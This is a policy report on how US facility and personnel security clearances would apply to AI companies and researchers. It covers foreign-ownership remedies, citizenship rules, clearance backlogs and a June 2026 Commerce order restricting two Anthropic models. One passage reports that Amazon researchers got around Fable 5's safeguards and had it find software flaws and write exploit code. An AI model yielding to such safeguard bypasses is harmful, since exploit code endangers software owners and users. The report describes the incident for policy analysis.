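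AI could add a lot of demand for facility clearances. If the government sponsored 500 AI companies and university groups in one year, that would equal 44 percent of the clearances DCSA issued in fiscal 2025. Many would have unusual ownership, and examiners would need to understand their work. MITRE describes a space company that DCSA told to build two launchpads, one for government payloads and one for commercial ones, so that it couldn't put commercial customers first. The company refused. An examiner who knew as little about AI as DCSA's did about space launch might ask an AI company to build separate training clusters for government and commercial work.

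There seems to be no reliable public figure for what small firms spend on getting a clearance. They pay for a security officer's time, legal advice and any changes to their governance. If a start-up employee earns $150,000 a year and spends half their time on security, that time costs $75,000 a year before benefits or legal fees. This is nearly 4 percent of sales for a company with $2 million in revenue, but a negligible share for one with $2 billion. Waiting for clearance may cost more, if the start-up has to keep paying specialists who cannot yet start work on the contract.

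### Schemes for newcomers

DARPA's BRIDGES scheme offers sponsorship to small firms and others that have not done classified defence research. Companies propose technology in subjects that DARPA has chosen, and DARPA selects which of them to sponsor for facility clearances. A selected company can begin the process without first persuading a large defence contractor to sponsor it. It still has to pass DCSA's usual review, and the scheme does not help even a good AI team if its work falls outside DARPA's chosen subjects.

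MITRE suggests another route through the DOD Enhanced Security Program, which it says the department underuses. A few of a company's technical and sales staff could read and answer classified requests for bids before the company had a sponsor. The company could then judge whether the work suited it before reorganising its board. MITRE also wants agencies to sponsor more small companies directly and to publish the DD 254 no later than the request for bids. Newcomers could use shared classified workspaces to avoid the cost of building their own, but would still need the clearance.

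Large AI developers have an easier option, which is to get a clearance for a subsidiary. Cooley GO's *Facility Security Clearance Basics* notes that some companies set up subsidiaries that work only for the US government, with classified work in mind. DCSA assesses the parent and the subsidiary separately and decides whether the parent needs a clearance too. A developer could therefore put a few hundred cleared employees in a subsidiary and keep most of its researchers at the parent. This would make joining the classified contractor system much cheaper, but the parent's research and its general model would remain outside that system.

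### When an investor is foreign

The government says that a company is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) if a foreign interest has the power to direct its decisions in a way that could expose classified information or harm classified work. The foreign interest does not have to use the power. There is no fixed percentage of shares that settles the matter. DCSA weighs several factors together, including:

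- the size and source of the foreign interest, and whether a foreign government owns or controls any of it
- the foreign country's record of spying on the United States, and its security agreements with Washington
- the company's record of obeying US law and of transferring technology without permission
- the sensitivity of the information the company would receive.

The rules on timing favour companies that already hold a clearance. An applicant under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) cannot have classified access until it has put protective measures in place. An existing contractor that comes under FOCI may keep its clearance while it negotiates those measures in good faith, provided nothing suggests that classified information is at risk.

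Where the foreign interest owns shares, the rule sets out five main remedies.

| Remedy | When it may be enough | What the foreign investor gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The investor cannot elect a director and has no right to a board seat | Any access to classified information; it keeps its shares and votes |
| Security control agreement | The investor has a right to a board seat but does not control the company | The same access, and it must accept at least one cleared outside director |
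| Special security agreement | The investor effectively owns or controls the company | A majority on the board; it keeps a minority voice in running the business |
| Proxy agreement | The investor owns enough that the government wants it kept out of management | Its votes, which pass to cleared US citizens whom the government approves |
| Voting trust | The same situation as for a proxy agreement | Its votes and the legal title to its shares |

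Proxy agreements and voting trusts remove most of the investor's power but do not reduce the company's access to classified information. The investor keeps the financial benefit of its shares and can retain a veto over a few major decisions, such as a merger or the sale of the company. Under a special security agreement, by contrast, the government must normally make an extra finding before the company can access Top Secret information or certain other sensitive categories. Other agencies must agree to the release of information in some of these categories, including intelligence and nuclear weapons data.

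The outside directors and the people who vote the investor's shares must be US citizens living in the country, hold clearances, and have had no previous involvement with the company or the investor. Under every remedy except a board resolution, the company must also have a permanent security committee on its board, and must meet with DCSA and report on its compliance every year. It must write a technology control plan covering foreign employees and visitors, and another plan to separate its networks from the investor's. If the investor provides the company with services, such as cloud computing, DCSA must approve a plan for those too. The company generally cannot share an address with a foreign parent.

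Foreign loans and income can also give foreigners influence over a company, even without voting rights. DCSA may ask a company to change a foreign loan, earn less of its income abroad, or prove that it could survive without foreign money. If a company will not accept the usual remedies, the government can in exceptional cases grant a limited clearance for one narrow contract. A company that a foreign government owns or controls cannot use a limited clearance to access the most sensitive information.

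MITRE found that final approval of these agreements and their supporting plans can take many months to years. Some agencies also avoid companies with foreign investors even after DCSA has approved the remedy, which removes much of a company's reason to accept it. MITRE recommends that contracting officials consider the approved remedy and the company's security rating instead of treating all foreign ownership as an unresolved risk.

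### How this might apply to OpenAI

SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, said at the end of 2025 that it owned about 11 percent of OpenAI. MGX, a state-backed investment firm in Abu Dhabi, had bought a smaller stake in 2024. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appoints the board of the business and can remove its members. No public document appears to show what DCSA has decided about OpenAI's ownership, so what follows is inference.

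If neither SoftBank nor MGX has a right to a seat on OpenAI's board, a board resolution that names them and their shares might be enough. If SoftBank gained a seat without gaining control, OpenAI would probably need a security control agreement and a cleared outside director. Although MGX's stake is smaller, DCSA would have reason to worry more about its links to a foreign government than about SoftBank's home country, Japan, which is a close US ally.

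The investors' funding may matter more than their voting rights. OpenAI has relied on SoftBank for a large share of its funding and is a partner in a data centre project in Abu Dhabi. DCSA could treat either relationship as a source of influence and ask OpenAI to separate the team that does classified work from the rest of the business. This would protect the classified work from foreign investors, but OpenAI could still show them unclassified research on its commercial models.

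### Complaints about foreign agreements and universities

The foreign-interests certificate changed in 2025, and contractors have complained about it since. In March 2026 Jane Dinkel, an industry member of the committee that advises the government on the NISP, asked DCSA to narrow question 11, which covers any agreements with foreign persons. Dinkel said companies spend months gathering details of irrelevant commercial deals, according to the National Archives' *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026). Dinkel also asked for more than the current 30 days to report significant changes in foreign ties, and proposed that companies email their DCSA representative in the meantime.

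An AI company with customers, data suppliers and computing contracts in dozens of countries could have a very long answer to question 11. Some of those agreements would matter, because a foreign supplier that can cut off a company's computing power has more influence than a foreign customer who pays $20 a month. DCSA could narrow the question by the size of an agreement or the power it gives the other party, but it would have to draw the line carefully, because even a small research partnership can give a foreign laboratory access to valuable methods.

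In May 2025, DCSA was already working on guidance and training for the certificate (National Archives, 2025). At the March 2026 meeting, it said a new clearance handbook was in draft and would reflect industry's comments. The minutes record no promise to change question 11.

Dinkel also argued that DCSA should not put universities through the same clearance process as companies, because they work differently. A university has trustees instead of shareholders, and its departments make many of their own agreements with foreign laboratories and students. Its president and trustees have authority over the whole institution, so DCSA may need to clear them or have the board exclude them, even if the classified project involves six people in one building. The university then has to list foreign ties from departments that have nothing to do with the project.

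The clearance review looks at the whole institution because a university president or a major foreign donor could put pressure on a small laboratory. One solution is to put the classified work in a separate organisation. MIT, for example, does classified research at Lincoln Laboratory, away from its main campus. This keeps security rules out of ordinary teaching, but it separates the work from most students and many faculty. A university without such a laboratory would have to create one or bring its central administration into the clearance process.

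### Ownership checks on unclassified contracts

Congress has extended ownership review beyond classified work. Section 847 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2020 requires the Defense Department to examine foreign ownership, control or influence at contractors and subcontractors with defence contracts worth more than $5 million, including unclassified contracts. Commercial products and services are generally exempt, unless a senior official decides that a purchase poses a security risk. An AI company selling the Pentagon the same model it sells to everyone else might therefore avoid the review, while one building a special model for the military would not.

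The department was still preparing to carry out the law in December 2025, when MITRE published its study. MITRE found that nobody had clearly defined the $5 million threshold. For example, a company with three $2 million contracts would exceed the threshold only if officials added the contracts together. Contractors also did not know when in the buying process the review would happen, or how main contractors should pass the requirement on to their suppliers.

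Section 847 has one advantage over a facility clearance for securing AI research, because it could cover companies that never handle classified information. But it examines only who has power over a company. It does not require cleared employees, guarded rooms or inspections of the computers that hold model weights. It could also slow facility clearances, because DCSA handles the ownership reviews for both. MITRE recommends treating companies with a facility clearance in good standing, including those with approved foreign-ownership remedies, as having already passed the section 847 review.

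## Who may work on classified AI, and who would be shut out?

Normally only US citizens can get a personnel clearance. Green-card holders, people on work visas and foreign students are ineligible, however long they have lived in the country. Most citizens who apply for a clearance get one. An AI team that moved into classified work would therefore probably lose far more people to the citizenship rule than to background checks.

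### How the government decides

Under the federal rule on eCFR, a company may request a personnel clearance only for someone whose access is essential to a classified contract. It must keep its requests to a minimum and may not build up "a cache of cleared employees". An AI company therefore could not clear its whole research staff in case a classified project came along. It could request a clearance for someone who has accepted a written job offer but not yet started, if that person will start within 45 days of becoming eligible.

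The applicant shows proof of citizenship and fills in the SF 86, a long questionnaire about relatives, past addresses, jobs, money, drugs and foreign contacts. The company's security officer may review the form only to check that it is complete, and may not share the answers with anyone else in the company. Investigators then compare the answers with records and interview people if necessary. Some agencies also require a polygraph. Naturalized citizens can apply on the same terms as people born in the United States.

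Officials judge the results against the 13 guidelines in Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4). The guidelines cover allegiance, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, handling of protected information, outside activities and misuse of computers. Few problems lead to automatic refusal. Officials consider how serious and recent the conduct was and whether it is likely to happen again, and they resolve any remaining doubt in favour of national security.

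Foreign influence would probably be the most common clearance issue for AI researchers. Suppose a researcher from Shanghai has become a US citizen, but her parents still live there. She can get a clearance, but officials will ask whether the Chinese government could pressure her through her parents. Regular visits and money sent home would make her case harder, even if she has done nothing wrong.

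If officials intend to refuse a contractor's employee a clearance, they must explain why in a Statement of Reasons, which the employee can contest. The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals reviews these statements. Its director, Perry Russell-Hunter, said in March 2026 that it had reviewed 1,024 in the past year and rejected 90 as factually or legally inaccurate, according to the National Archives minutes. Someone with only a temporary clearance has less protection, because the government can withdraw it and the holder has no right to appeal.

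### What cleared people must report

A clearance also brings continuing duties, most of them set by a companion directive, SEAD 3. Cleared people must report unofficial foreign travel, normally before they leave. They must also report continuing relationships of affection or personal obligation with foreign nationals, and any contact with someone they suspect of working for a foreign intelligence service. Top Secret holders must report more, including foreign bank accounts and property. Employers must report adverse information about cleared staff, which the rule defines to include anything that reflects badly on a person's integrity or character.

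Cleared researchers do not normally have to report casual contact with foreigners at public events, such as a chat at a conference, but they would have to report a close friendship that grew out of it. These reporting duties take little time for an engineer who seldom travels abroad and whose friends are mostly American. But many AI researchers have foreign co-authors, former classmates and spouses, and go to conferences abroad several times a year, so they would have much more to report. Each report could raise a new question under the foreign influence guideline.

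### The exception for non-citizens

The rule requires contractors to make "every effort" to keep non-citizens out of jobs that may require classified access. The one exception is the limited access authorization, which the government may grant in rare circumstances if the person has unique or unusual skills urgently needed for a specific contract and no cleared or clearable citizen is readily available. A senior official at the agency that awarded the contract must approve the request.

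The authorization does not cover Top Secret information, nuclear weapons data, intelligence or communications security information. It also excludes anything the government has not approved for release to the person's country. A British specialist might therefore be allowed to help with a Secret sonar project if officials had already decided that Britain could have the data, but a Chinese specialist with the same skills would almost certainly be refused because officials would have to approve the data for release to China. Non-citizens also cannot get temporary access while they wait for authorization.

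The exception would be of little use to an AI laboratory that wanted to keep its foreign researchers. It covers specified information for a single contract, while researchers tend to move between projects. It would not help under Aschenbrenner's proposal to put all research staff in SCIFs, because those rooms exist to protect intelligence information, which the exception does not cover. A company would also struggle to argue that 30 members of the same team each had unique skills.

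### What the 98 percent figure leaves out

Russell-Hunter told the March meeting that 98 percent of clearance applications and reinvestigations end favourably, which suggests that most citizens whose employers put them forward would be cleared. The rate for new applicants may be lower, because the figure includes people who already hold clearances and have passed before. Assuming every reinvestigation succeeded, the rate for new applicants would be 96 percent if reinvestigations made up half of all decisions, and 90 percent if they made up four-fifths.

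The figure also leaves out everyone who never reaches a decision, so a programme could approve 98 percent of its applicants and still exclude most of the people it would like to hire. Non-citizens rarely enter the process, because employers know they are ineligible. Some citizens do not apply because they expect to fail, dislike the questions or have a better offer elsewhere.

The applicants counted in the figure mostly work for defence contractors and chose jobs that require clearance. Citizens at AI companies are likely to have more foreign relatives and contacts, so their success rate could be lower.

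### How many AI researchers are not citizens?

Companies do not publish this number. The best-known substitute is the 70 percent estimate that Just Security cited, which comes from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It counts anyone born or educated abroad, and the largest groups came from China and India. The estimate therefore includes people who could get a clearance, such as someone who arrived from India at four and became a citizen at 20, and perhaps an American with a degree from Oxford.

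Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, use the country of a researcher's first degree as a rough guide to origin. Their sample was 675 authors whose papers were accepted in 2019 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of those who worked at US institutions, 31 percent took their first degree in the United States and 27 percent in China. These figures show how much American AI relies on immigrants, but not how many of them have since become citizens.

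Figures on doctorates give a closer estimate of who would be shut out. The National Security Policy Center (2026) reports that international students earned nearly 60 percent of AI-related PhDs at American universities over the past decade. Lawfare also reports that non-citizens earn the majority. Some of these graduates leave the country and others eventually become citizens, but an immigrant must usually hold a green card for five years before applying for citizenship. Young researchers are therefore more likely to be ineligible than senior ones.

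At the other end, Economic Innovation Group's *H-1B Workers are Critical for AI Dominance* estimates that people on H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled workers, make up 4.3 percent of the US AI workforce. The figure leaves out green-card holders, recent graduates on student visas and people with other work visas. It also covers perhaps 50,000 to 200,000 workers, most of whom do not develop the most advanced models. H-1B workers are far more common at some companies. Meta received approvals for about 6,300 H-1B visas in 2025, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025), although these were for the whole company, not just its AI staff.

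The table applies three possible shares to a team of 100. The first uses the H-1B estimate. The second takes the 70 percent estimate and assumes that half of those people are now citizens. The third uses the share of doctorates.

| Team of 100 | Non-citizens | Citizens left | Left if 98 percent of them pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resembles the AI workforce, counting only H-1B holders | 4 | 96 | 94 |
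| Leading AI laboratory (assumed) | 35 | 65 | 64 |
| Resembles recent AI doctorates | 60 | 40 | 39 |

In the middle case, the citizenship rule removes 35 people and adjudication removes one. The effect on the research would depend on what those 35 people did. A laboratory could probably replace people who maintain its data pipelines, but it would find it much harder to replace the few who know why the last large training run failed. If the laboratory kept most of its work unclassified, it could move the 35 to other projects, but they could no longer help with the classified one.

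### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The closest thing to a trial of excluding foreign researchers came on June 12, 2026, when the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models, though no classified information was involved. Anthropic had released the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days earlier. They shared an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence.

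Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the government acted after learning of this, and that weaker models could do the same things. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

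*US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the licence requirement for foreign nationals covered Anthropic's own employees, many of whom are foreign. When Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, it said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was complying, but objected that a narrow flaw did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users.

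The department relied on the "deemed export" rule, under which giving controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that letting someone type questions into a model gives them the technology, since they never see its weights or code, but says that access to the weights probably does. If so, the department's legal argument was weak for customers but stronger for some of Anthropic's own researchers.

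The order covered a different group from the clearance rules. Green-card holders could have kept their access under the order, because export rules do not treat them as foreign persons, but they could not get a clearance.

A letter of June 26 allowed Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again, along with a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed under restriction until June 30, when the department withdrew all the controls. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. It had also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases.

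Anthropic's account of the settlement lists no new checks on foreign staff. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) said it was unclear what the company had changed to address foreign access. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one.

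The episode shows that the government can cut foreign researchers off from an unclassified model within hours, at least until a court intervenes. It is poor evidence of how much harm excluding them would do, because the restrictions on Anthropic's foreign staff lasted 14 days for one model and 18 for the other, too short to show whether people would resign or projects would fail. Anthropic's two statements describe the disruption to customers but not to its research.

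The order is also weak evidence that foreign staff are a security risk. The government was reacting to a flaw in the model's safeguards, and neither the order nor the settlement accused an employee of anything. But the idea of restricting foreign staff predates the order. Just Security, citing The Information, reports that administration officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees at US laboratories from the most advanced models, and that industry objections kept this out of the June executive order.

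### The case for exclusion

Some members of Congress want to exclude Chinese nationals even from unclassified government research. In January 2026, 11 Republican senators asked Energy Secretary Chris Wright to protect the Genesis Mission, his department's AI programme, by barring Chinese nationals from all national laboratory sites, information and technology. According to their letter (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton, Senators to Wright*, 2026), about 3,200 Chinese nationals received approval for access in fiscal year 2024, not counting permanent residents.

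The senators give three reasons why vetting is not enough. The department's counterintelligence office cannot keep up with the number of people. China hides its nationals' links to the Communist Party, so a check may find nothing. And the Chinese government can force even a scientist with no such links to hand over what they have learned.

More staff could fix the first problem, and better intelligence could reduce the second. The third is harder to solve, because a background check mostly covers what a person has already done. A researcher might be honest when the laboratory hires her and come under pressure five years later, when police visit her parents. Two of the senators, Tom Cotton and Mike Lee, returned to this point in a June 23 letter (Office of Senator Mike Lee, 2026). They argue that China's National Intelligence Law obliges every Chinese citizen to help its intelligence services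 on demand, wherever that person lives.

However, a naturalised citizen with parents in China can face the same threats, and the clearance system deals with that risk by examining each case. The senators would use nationality as a simpler test. It would exclude some people whom China could coerce, along with many who would never spy, and it would miss citizens who spy for money. The January letter claims that Chinese nationals at the laboratories "will turn everything they know over to the CCP", but neither letter describes a case in which one of them stole AI research.

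According to the June letter, Chinese nationals made about 1,900 short visits and held about 1,300 long research assignments and 2,100 jobs in fiscal year 2025. These figures show how many people a ban could affect, but some people may appear in more than one category, and the letter does not include a count of those who work on AI. The senators ask the department whether any of these Chinese nationals have access to export-controlled technology.

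Cotton and Lee introduced the GATE Act in March 2025 and say that Democrats are blocking it in committee (Office of Senator Mike Lee, *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs*, 2026). A House version that followed in August 2026 would bar nationals of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba from all 17 national laboratories (Washington Free Beacon, *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs*, 2026). This would go much further than the clearance rules, which already keep these people out of nearly all classified work but let them do unclassified research.

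### Where excluded researchers might go

Excluding foreign researchers could also help the countries that the rules are meant to hold back. Sheehan and Zhuang tracked the 100 researchers in their 2019 sample who had earned their first degree in China and then worked at US institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions and ten had moved to Chinese ones. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and founded Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models. Two others took leading roles at large Chinese technology companies, and five became professors at top universities.

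The fact that 87 stayed suggests that most Chinese-born researchers want to remain in the United States if they can, although staying does not prove that a person has kept the country's secrets. Yang's career shows how much a rival can gain from one person, but there is no sign that a security rule pushed him out, so it does not show that exclusion drives people away. The study covers people who were already established in the United States by 2019. Younger researchers may choose differently, and Sheehan and Zhuang see signs that more of them are staying in China from the start.

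Suspicion has also affected researchers already in the country. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42 percent said they felt racially profiled by the US government. The survey followed several high-profile prosecutions of Chinese researchers, many of which collapsed. Just Security argues that broad exclusion would push the best researchers towards foreign competitors, and notes that Beijing recruits them through programmes such as Qiming. It favours judging people by their contacts and conduct instead.

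A citizenship rule would also affect allies. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the June order encouraged other countries to build their own models by showing that Washington could cut off allied users overnight. It cites a group of companies, including BAE Systems, that plans to design a fully British model. A British or French researcher shut out of American work would have more places to go if such projects succeeded.

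How many people would leave depends largely on how much research requires a clearance. If a laboratory classified one project in 20, most of its foreign researchers could carry on as before. If it moved all of its research into SCIFs, as Aschenbrenner proposes, they would have nothing to work on there. They would have to change fields, join a company with looser rules or go abroad, taking what they knew with them.

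### Would eligible researchers apply?

Citizens can also refuse to do classified work, though the best evidence so far is about objections to military work more than to clearances. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter opposing Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew the contract. The AI firm that lost 12 candidates over a federal research award had a similar problem. These people objected to the purpose of the work, and some of them might accept a clearance to protect a civilian model from theft.

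Other researchers might support the purpose but dislike the personal questions, the reporting duties or the limits on publishing. A researcher whose career depends on published papers would give up more than an engineer whose employer already keeps their work secret. The wait for a clearance decision could also put off people with other job offers.

Even a modest refusal rate would exclude more people than clearance denials would. In the middle row of the table, 65 of the team's 100 members are citizens. If one in five of them declined to apply and 98 percent of the rest passed, 51 people could do the classified work. A survey of citizens at AI laboratories could replace the one-in-five guess with an estimate, especially if it had separate questions about military projects and about clearances meant only to protect the laboratory's own models.

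## How long do personnel clearances take, and what would a surge of AI researchers do to the queue?

In September 2026, contractor employees waited an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance and 197 days for a Secret one. If 200 AI performers each put 50 people forward for Top Secret, the 10,000 extra cases would increase DCSA's annual investigations at that level by about 7 percent. Deciding the cases would be harder, because the surge would be more than three times the roughly 3,000 contractor Top Secret cases that were awaiting a decision in early 2026. The last people in the surge might wait three to six months longer than usual.

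### The three stages and two shortcuts

Initiation begins when the applicant submits the questionnaire and ends when officials send it to investigators. The investigation follows, and then adjudication, the decision on whether the person is eligible. ClearanceJobs reports DCSA's latest averages for contractors' employees:

| Clearance | Initiation | Investigation | Adjudication | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
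| Top Secret | 20 days | 97 days | 126 days | 243 days |
| Secret | 21 days | 59 days | 117 days | 197 days |

Adjudication takes longer than investigation at both levels, so an AI programme would save little time by classifying its work as Secret instead of Top Secret. The lighter investigation for Secret takes 38 fewer days, but adjudicators finish only nine days sooner.

Both waits are far longer than the government's targets. The Performance Accountability Council, a group of senior officials in charge of vetting reform, wants agencies to finish Top Secret-level cases in 75 days and Secret-level cases in 40. Its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* covering the last half of 2025 rates performance against those targets as poor.

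Some people can start earlier with an interim clearance, which the government grants after preliminary checks while the full investigation continues. People who already hold a clearance can use reciprocity, which means that one agency accepts another's clearance decision. Moves within the Defense Department took about two days in the spring of 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026).

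Moves between departments are harder to measure, because the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) has lacked reliable data on how often agencies accept each other's clearances. ODNI is developing a system called TORIS to share vetting records among intelligence agencies, but in March 2026 it could not give a launch date. This reciprocity helps defence firms, which can hire people who are already cleared, but it would do little for an AI laboratory whose researchers have never held a clearance.

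### Why older figures look better

For the last three months of 2025, DCSA reported averages of 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret, but those averages left out the slowest 10 percent of cases. The September figures include every case. This change of method could explain the entire rise from 227 to 243 days, so the process may not have become slower.

Some official charts also cover only one stage. The Performance Accountability Council reports that the time DCSA takes for Top Secret-level investigations fell from 157 days to 60. The 60-day figure is government-wide and excludes both the slowest tenth of cases and adjudication. A laboratory that mistook it for the full wait would expect its researchers to be cleared about six months too early.

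Even the figures that agencies meant to be comparable have often been wrong. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) reports errors in 36 of the 42 timeliness statistics from the spring of 2024 that auditors checked. Most came from one mistake at DCSA, which removed the slowest 10 percent of cases separately for each stage. It was supposed to remove the slowest 10 percent once, based on their total time, and calculate every average from the remaining cases.

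For example, suppose eight of ten cases each take 100 days to investigate and 30 to adjudicate. The ninth takes 400 days to investigate and 30 to adjudicate, and the tenth takes 100 and 200. The correct method drops the ninth case, which has the longest total, and gives an average adjudication time of 49 days. DCSA's method would instead drop the tenth case when calculating adjudication time, giving an average of 30 days.

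This mistake made the process look faster than it was from 2020 to 2024, in figures given to Congress and the public. ODNI once concluded that the Defense Department had met a target for contractors when it had missed it. DCSA corrected its method from the start of fiscal year 2025, so the 227-day and 243-day figures should not contain this error.

But GAO also found errors of less than 20 percent in half of the timeliness statistics that DCSA's mistake had not affected. If the September average were off by nearly 20 percent, the true average could be from about 195 to 290 days.

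ODNI's official clearance times also excluded the time applicants spent filling in the questionnaire, usually three to ten days, and the two to five days some needed to correct it. ODNI planned to include this time in a new measure in fiscal year 2026. Researchers with many foreign contacts to list would probably take longer than most applicants to complete the questionnaire.

### How the delay moved to adjudication

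The number of unfinished investigations at DCSA peaked at 725,000 in April 2018, stood at just over 290,000 in September 2024, and had fallen to about 100,000 by January 2026, according to ClearanceJobs' *DCSA's identity crisis, congressional scrutiny and GAO's stark warnings* (2026). These totals include checks on people applying for federal jobs that need no clearance.

DCSA achieved part of the improvement by working with the FBI to clear a backlog of name checks. It also adopted some newer investigation standards and sped up its reviews of finished cases.

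However, each finished investigation then needs an adjudicator. DCSA slides published by the National Archives show that the number of contractor cases under investigation fell from 23,800 to 13,500 between the end of September 2025 and February 21, 2026, while the number in adjudication rose from 5,800 to about 12,100. The number of Top Secret-level cases in adjudication nearly doubled, from 1,600 to 3,000.

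The meeting's minutes call these 3,000 cases a backlog, but the slide labels them "pending", so the count probably includes some that had just arrived. Even so, DCSA had finished investigations faster than its adjudicators could decide the cases.

DCSA's Donna McLeod told the meeting that adjudicators were also busy with incident reports and problems found by continuous vetting. McLeod expected that a plan to close simple cases quickly would make a significant difference in the next quarter. The September figures don't show an improvement. Adjudication of Top Secret cases averaged 126 days, compared with 68 in late 2025, although the earlier number left out the slowest cases.

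The queue of investigations that AI researchers would join has grown again. It passed 152,000 in the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 (April to June). Continuous vetting problems awaiting investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 that quarter, which would explain about a third of the increase since January. The rest came from the military and other agencies, which were hiring more people or moving existing staff into more sensitive jobs.

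### The computer system that was due in 2019

The government hopes to speed up decisions mainly through the National Background Investigation Services (NBIS), a computer system meant to handle vetting from application to continuous checks. The Defense Department began developing it in 2016, after the theft of clearance files from the Office of Personnel Management, and planned to finish in 2019. It now aims to finish by the end of fiscal year 2027.

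*Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), GAO's assessment for a House subcommittee, reports that the department spent $2.4 billion from fiscal 2017 through 2024 on developing NBIS and keeping the old systems running. The department expects to spend another $2.2 billion through 2031. After missing several deadlines, DCSA paused the project in 2024 and decided to modernise the old systems instead of replacing them entirely.

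GAO considers the new cost estimate reliable, but not the schedule. The project's managers have not worked out which tasks would delay the whole project if they ran late, or calculated the risk of missing the completion date. They told GAO that neither step is necessary because they develop the software in short cycles. But between April 2025 and January 2026, the government pushed back at least 46 percent of the reform milestones that depend on NBIS.

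These delays affect adjudication because officials want NBIS to approve low-risk cases automatically, which would give adjudicators more time for difficult ones. An AI programme that began hiring in 2027 could not count on automatic approvals.

### Continuous vetting

The government used to reinvestigate cleared people at fixed intervals, often every five years. Continuous vetting replaces this with automated checks of criminal, financial and other records, which alert security staff when something needs attention. DCSA estimates that continuous vetting finds problems an average of three years earlier for people in high-risk positions and seven years earlier for those in moderate-risk positions.

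About 984,000 contractor employees are enrolled in continuous vetting, which produces about 1.13 new actionable alerts per quarter for every 100 people. At that rate, 10,000 cleared AI researchers would generate about 450 actionable alerts a year. Someone has to investigate each one, and quarterly alerts across the government rose from about 30,000 in fiscal 2023 to more than 100,000 by the spring of 2025.

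An unresolved alert can stop a cleared person from moving to another contract or programme, even if they are still working in their current job. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that LaToya Coleman of the defence contractor MANTECH asked DCSA to say how long such cases should take. DCSA said it was working on better measurements.

The Department of Homeland Security publishes averages for its own components. In the slides for the March meeting, these averages ranged from 15 to 71 days. A 71-day delay would be a serious nuisance in an AI laboratory, where researchers often move between projects.

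### What 10,000 more cases would do

Suppose the government funds 200 AI performers and each requests Top Secret clearances for 50 citizens who do not have one, about the number left in the earlier example of a 100-person laboratory team. That would create 10,000 cases. If each performer needed only 20 cleared people, the total would be 4,000, and the delays below would shrink in proportion.

Investigators could probably cope if 10,000 new cases arrived gradually. DCSA carried out 142,800 Top Secret-level investigations in fiscal 2025 (Overbaugh 2026, *Overbaugh Written Statement*), and at that rate 10,000 would take about 26 days. The new cases would also equal less than 7 percent of the 152,000 investigations of all kinds that were pending in mid-2026.

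Contractors had 4,900 Top Secret-level cases under investigation in February. Adding 10,000 AI researchers at once would raise that to 14,900, more than before DCSA's winter push to reduce the caseload. The researchers' cases may also take longer than average to investigate because of their foreign ties.

The 10,000 cases would then reach adjudicators, who had 3,000 such cases from contractors in February. DCSA does not appear to publish how many of these it can decide in a week, but its slides give a rough minimum. Contractors' pending Top Secret-level cases, in investigation or adjudication, fell from 13,900 to 7,900 in just under 21 weeks. That is a net drop of about 290 a week, and DCSA must have finished more than that because new applications were also arriving.

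If adjudicators decide *C* cases a week in order of arrival, a new case behind *Q* others waits *Q*/*C* weeks. The table uses three values of *C* and assumes all 10,000 cases reach adjudicators on the same day. The last column also assumes ordinary cases take up 90 percent of the adjudicators' capacity.

| Decisions per week | Wait behind 3,000 cases | Wait for the last person in the surge | Time until the queue is back to 3,000 |
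|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 53 days | 228 days | 4.8 years |
| 600 | 35 days | 152 days | 3.2 years |
| 800 | 26 days | 114 days | 2.4 years |

The waits in the second column are much shorter than the 126 days that adjudication took in September. The queue may have grown since February, and real cases also stop while officials wait for missing information. The table is therefore more reliable for the extra delay than for the total wait.

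The last person in the surge would wait 88 to 175 days longer than they would have without it. The average person in the surge would wait about half that much longer, for a total of 290 to 330 days for a Top Secret clearance. Other contractors' employees who applied after the surge would face similar delays.

The recovery time depends heavily on the assumption that ordinary cases use 90 percent of capacity. At 600 decisions a week, that would leave room for 60 other cases, so the queue would take more than three years to recover. If ordinary cases used half the capacity, the queue would recover in about eight months.

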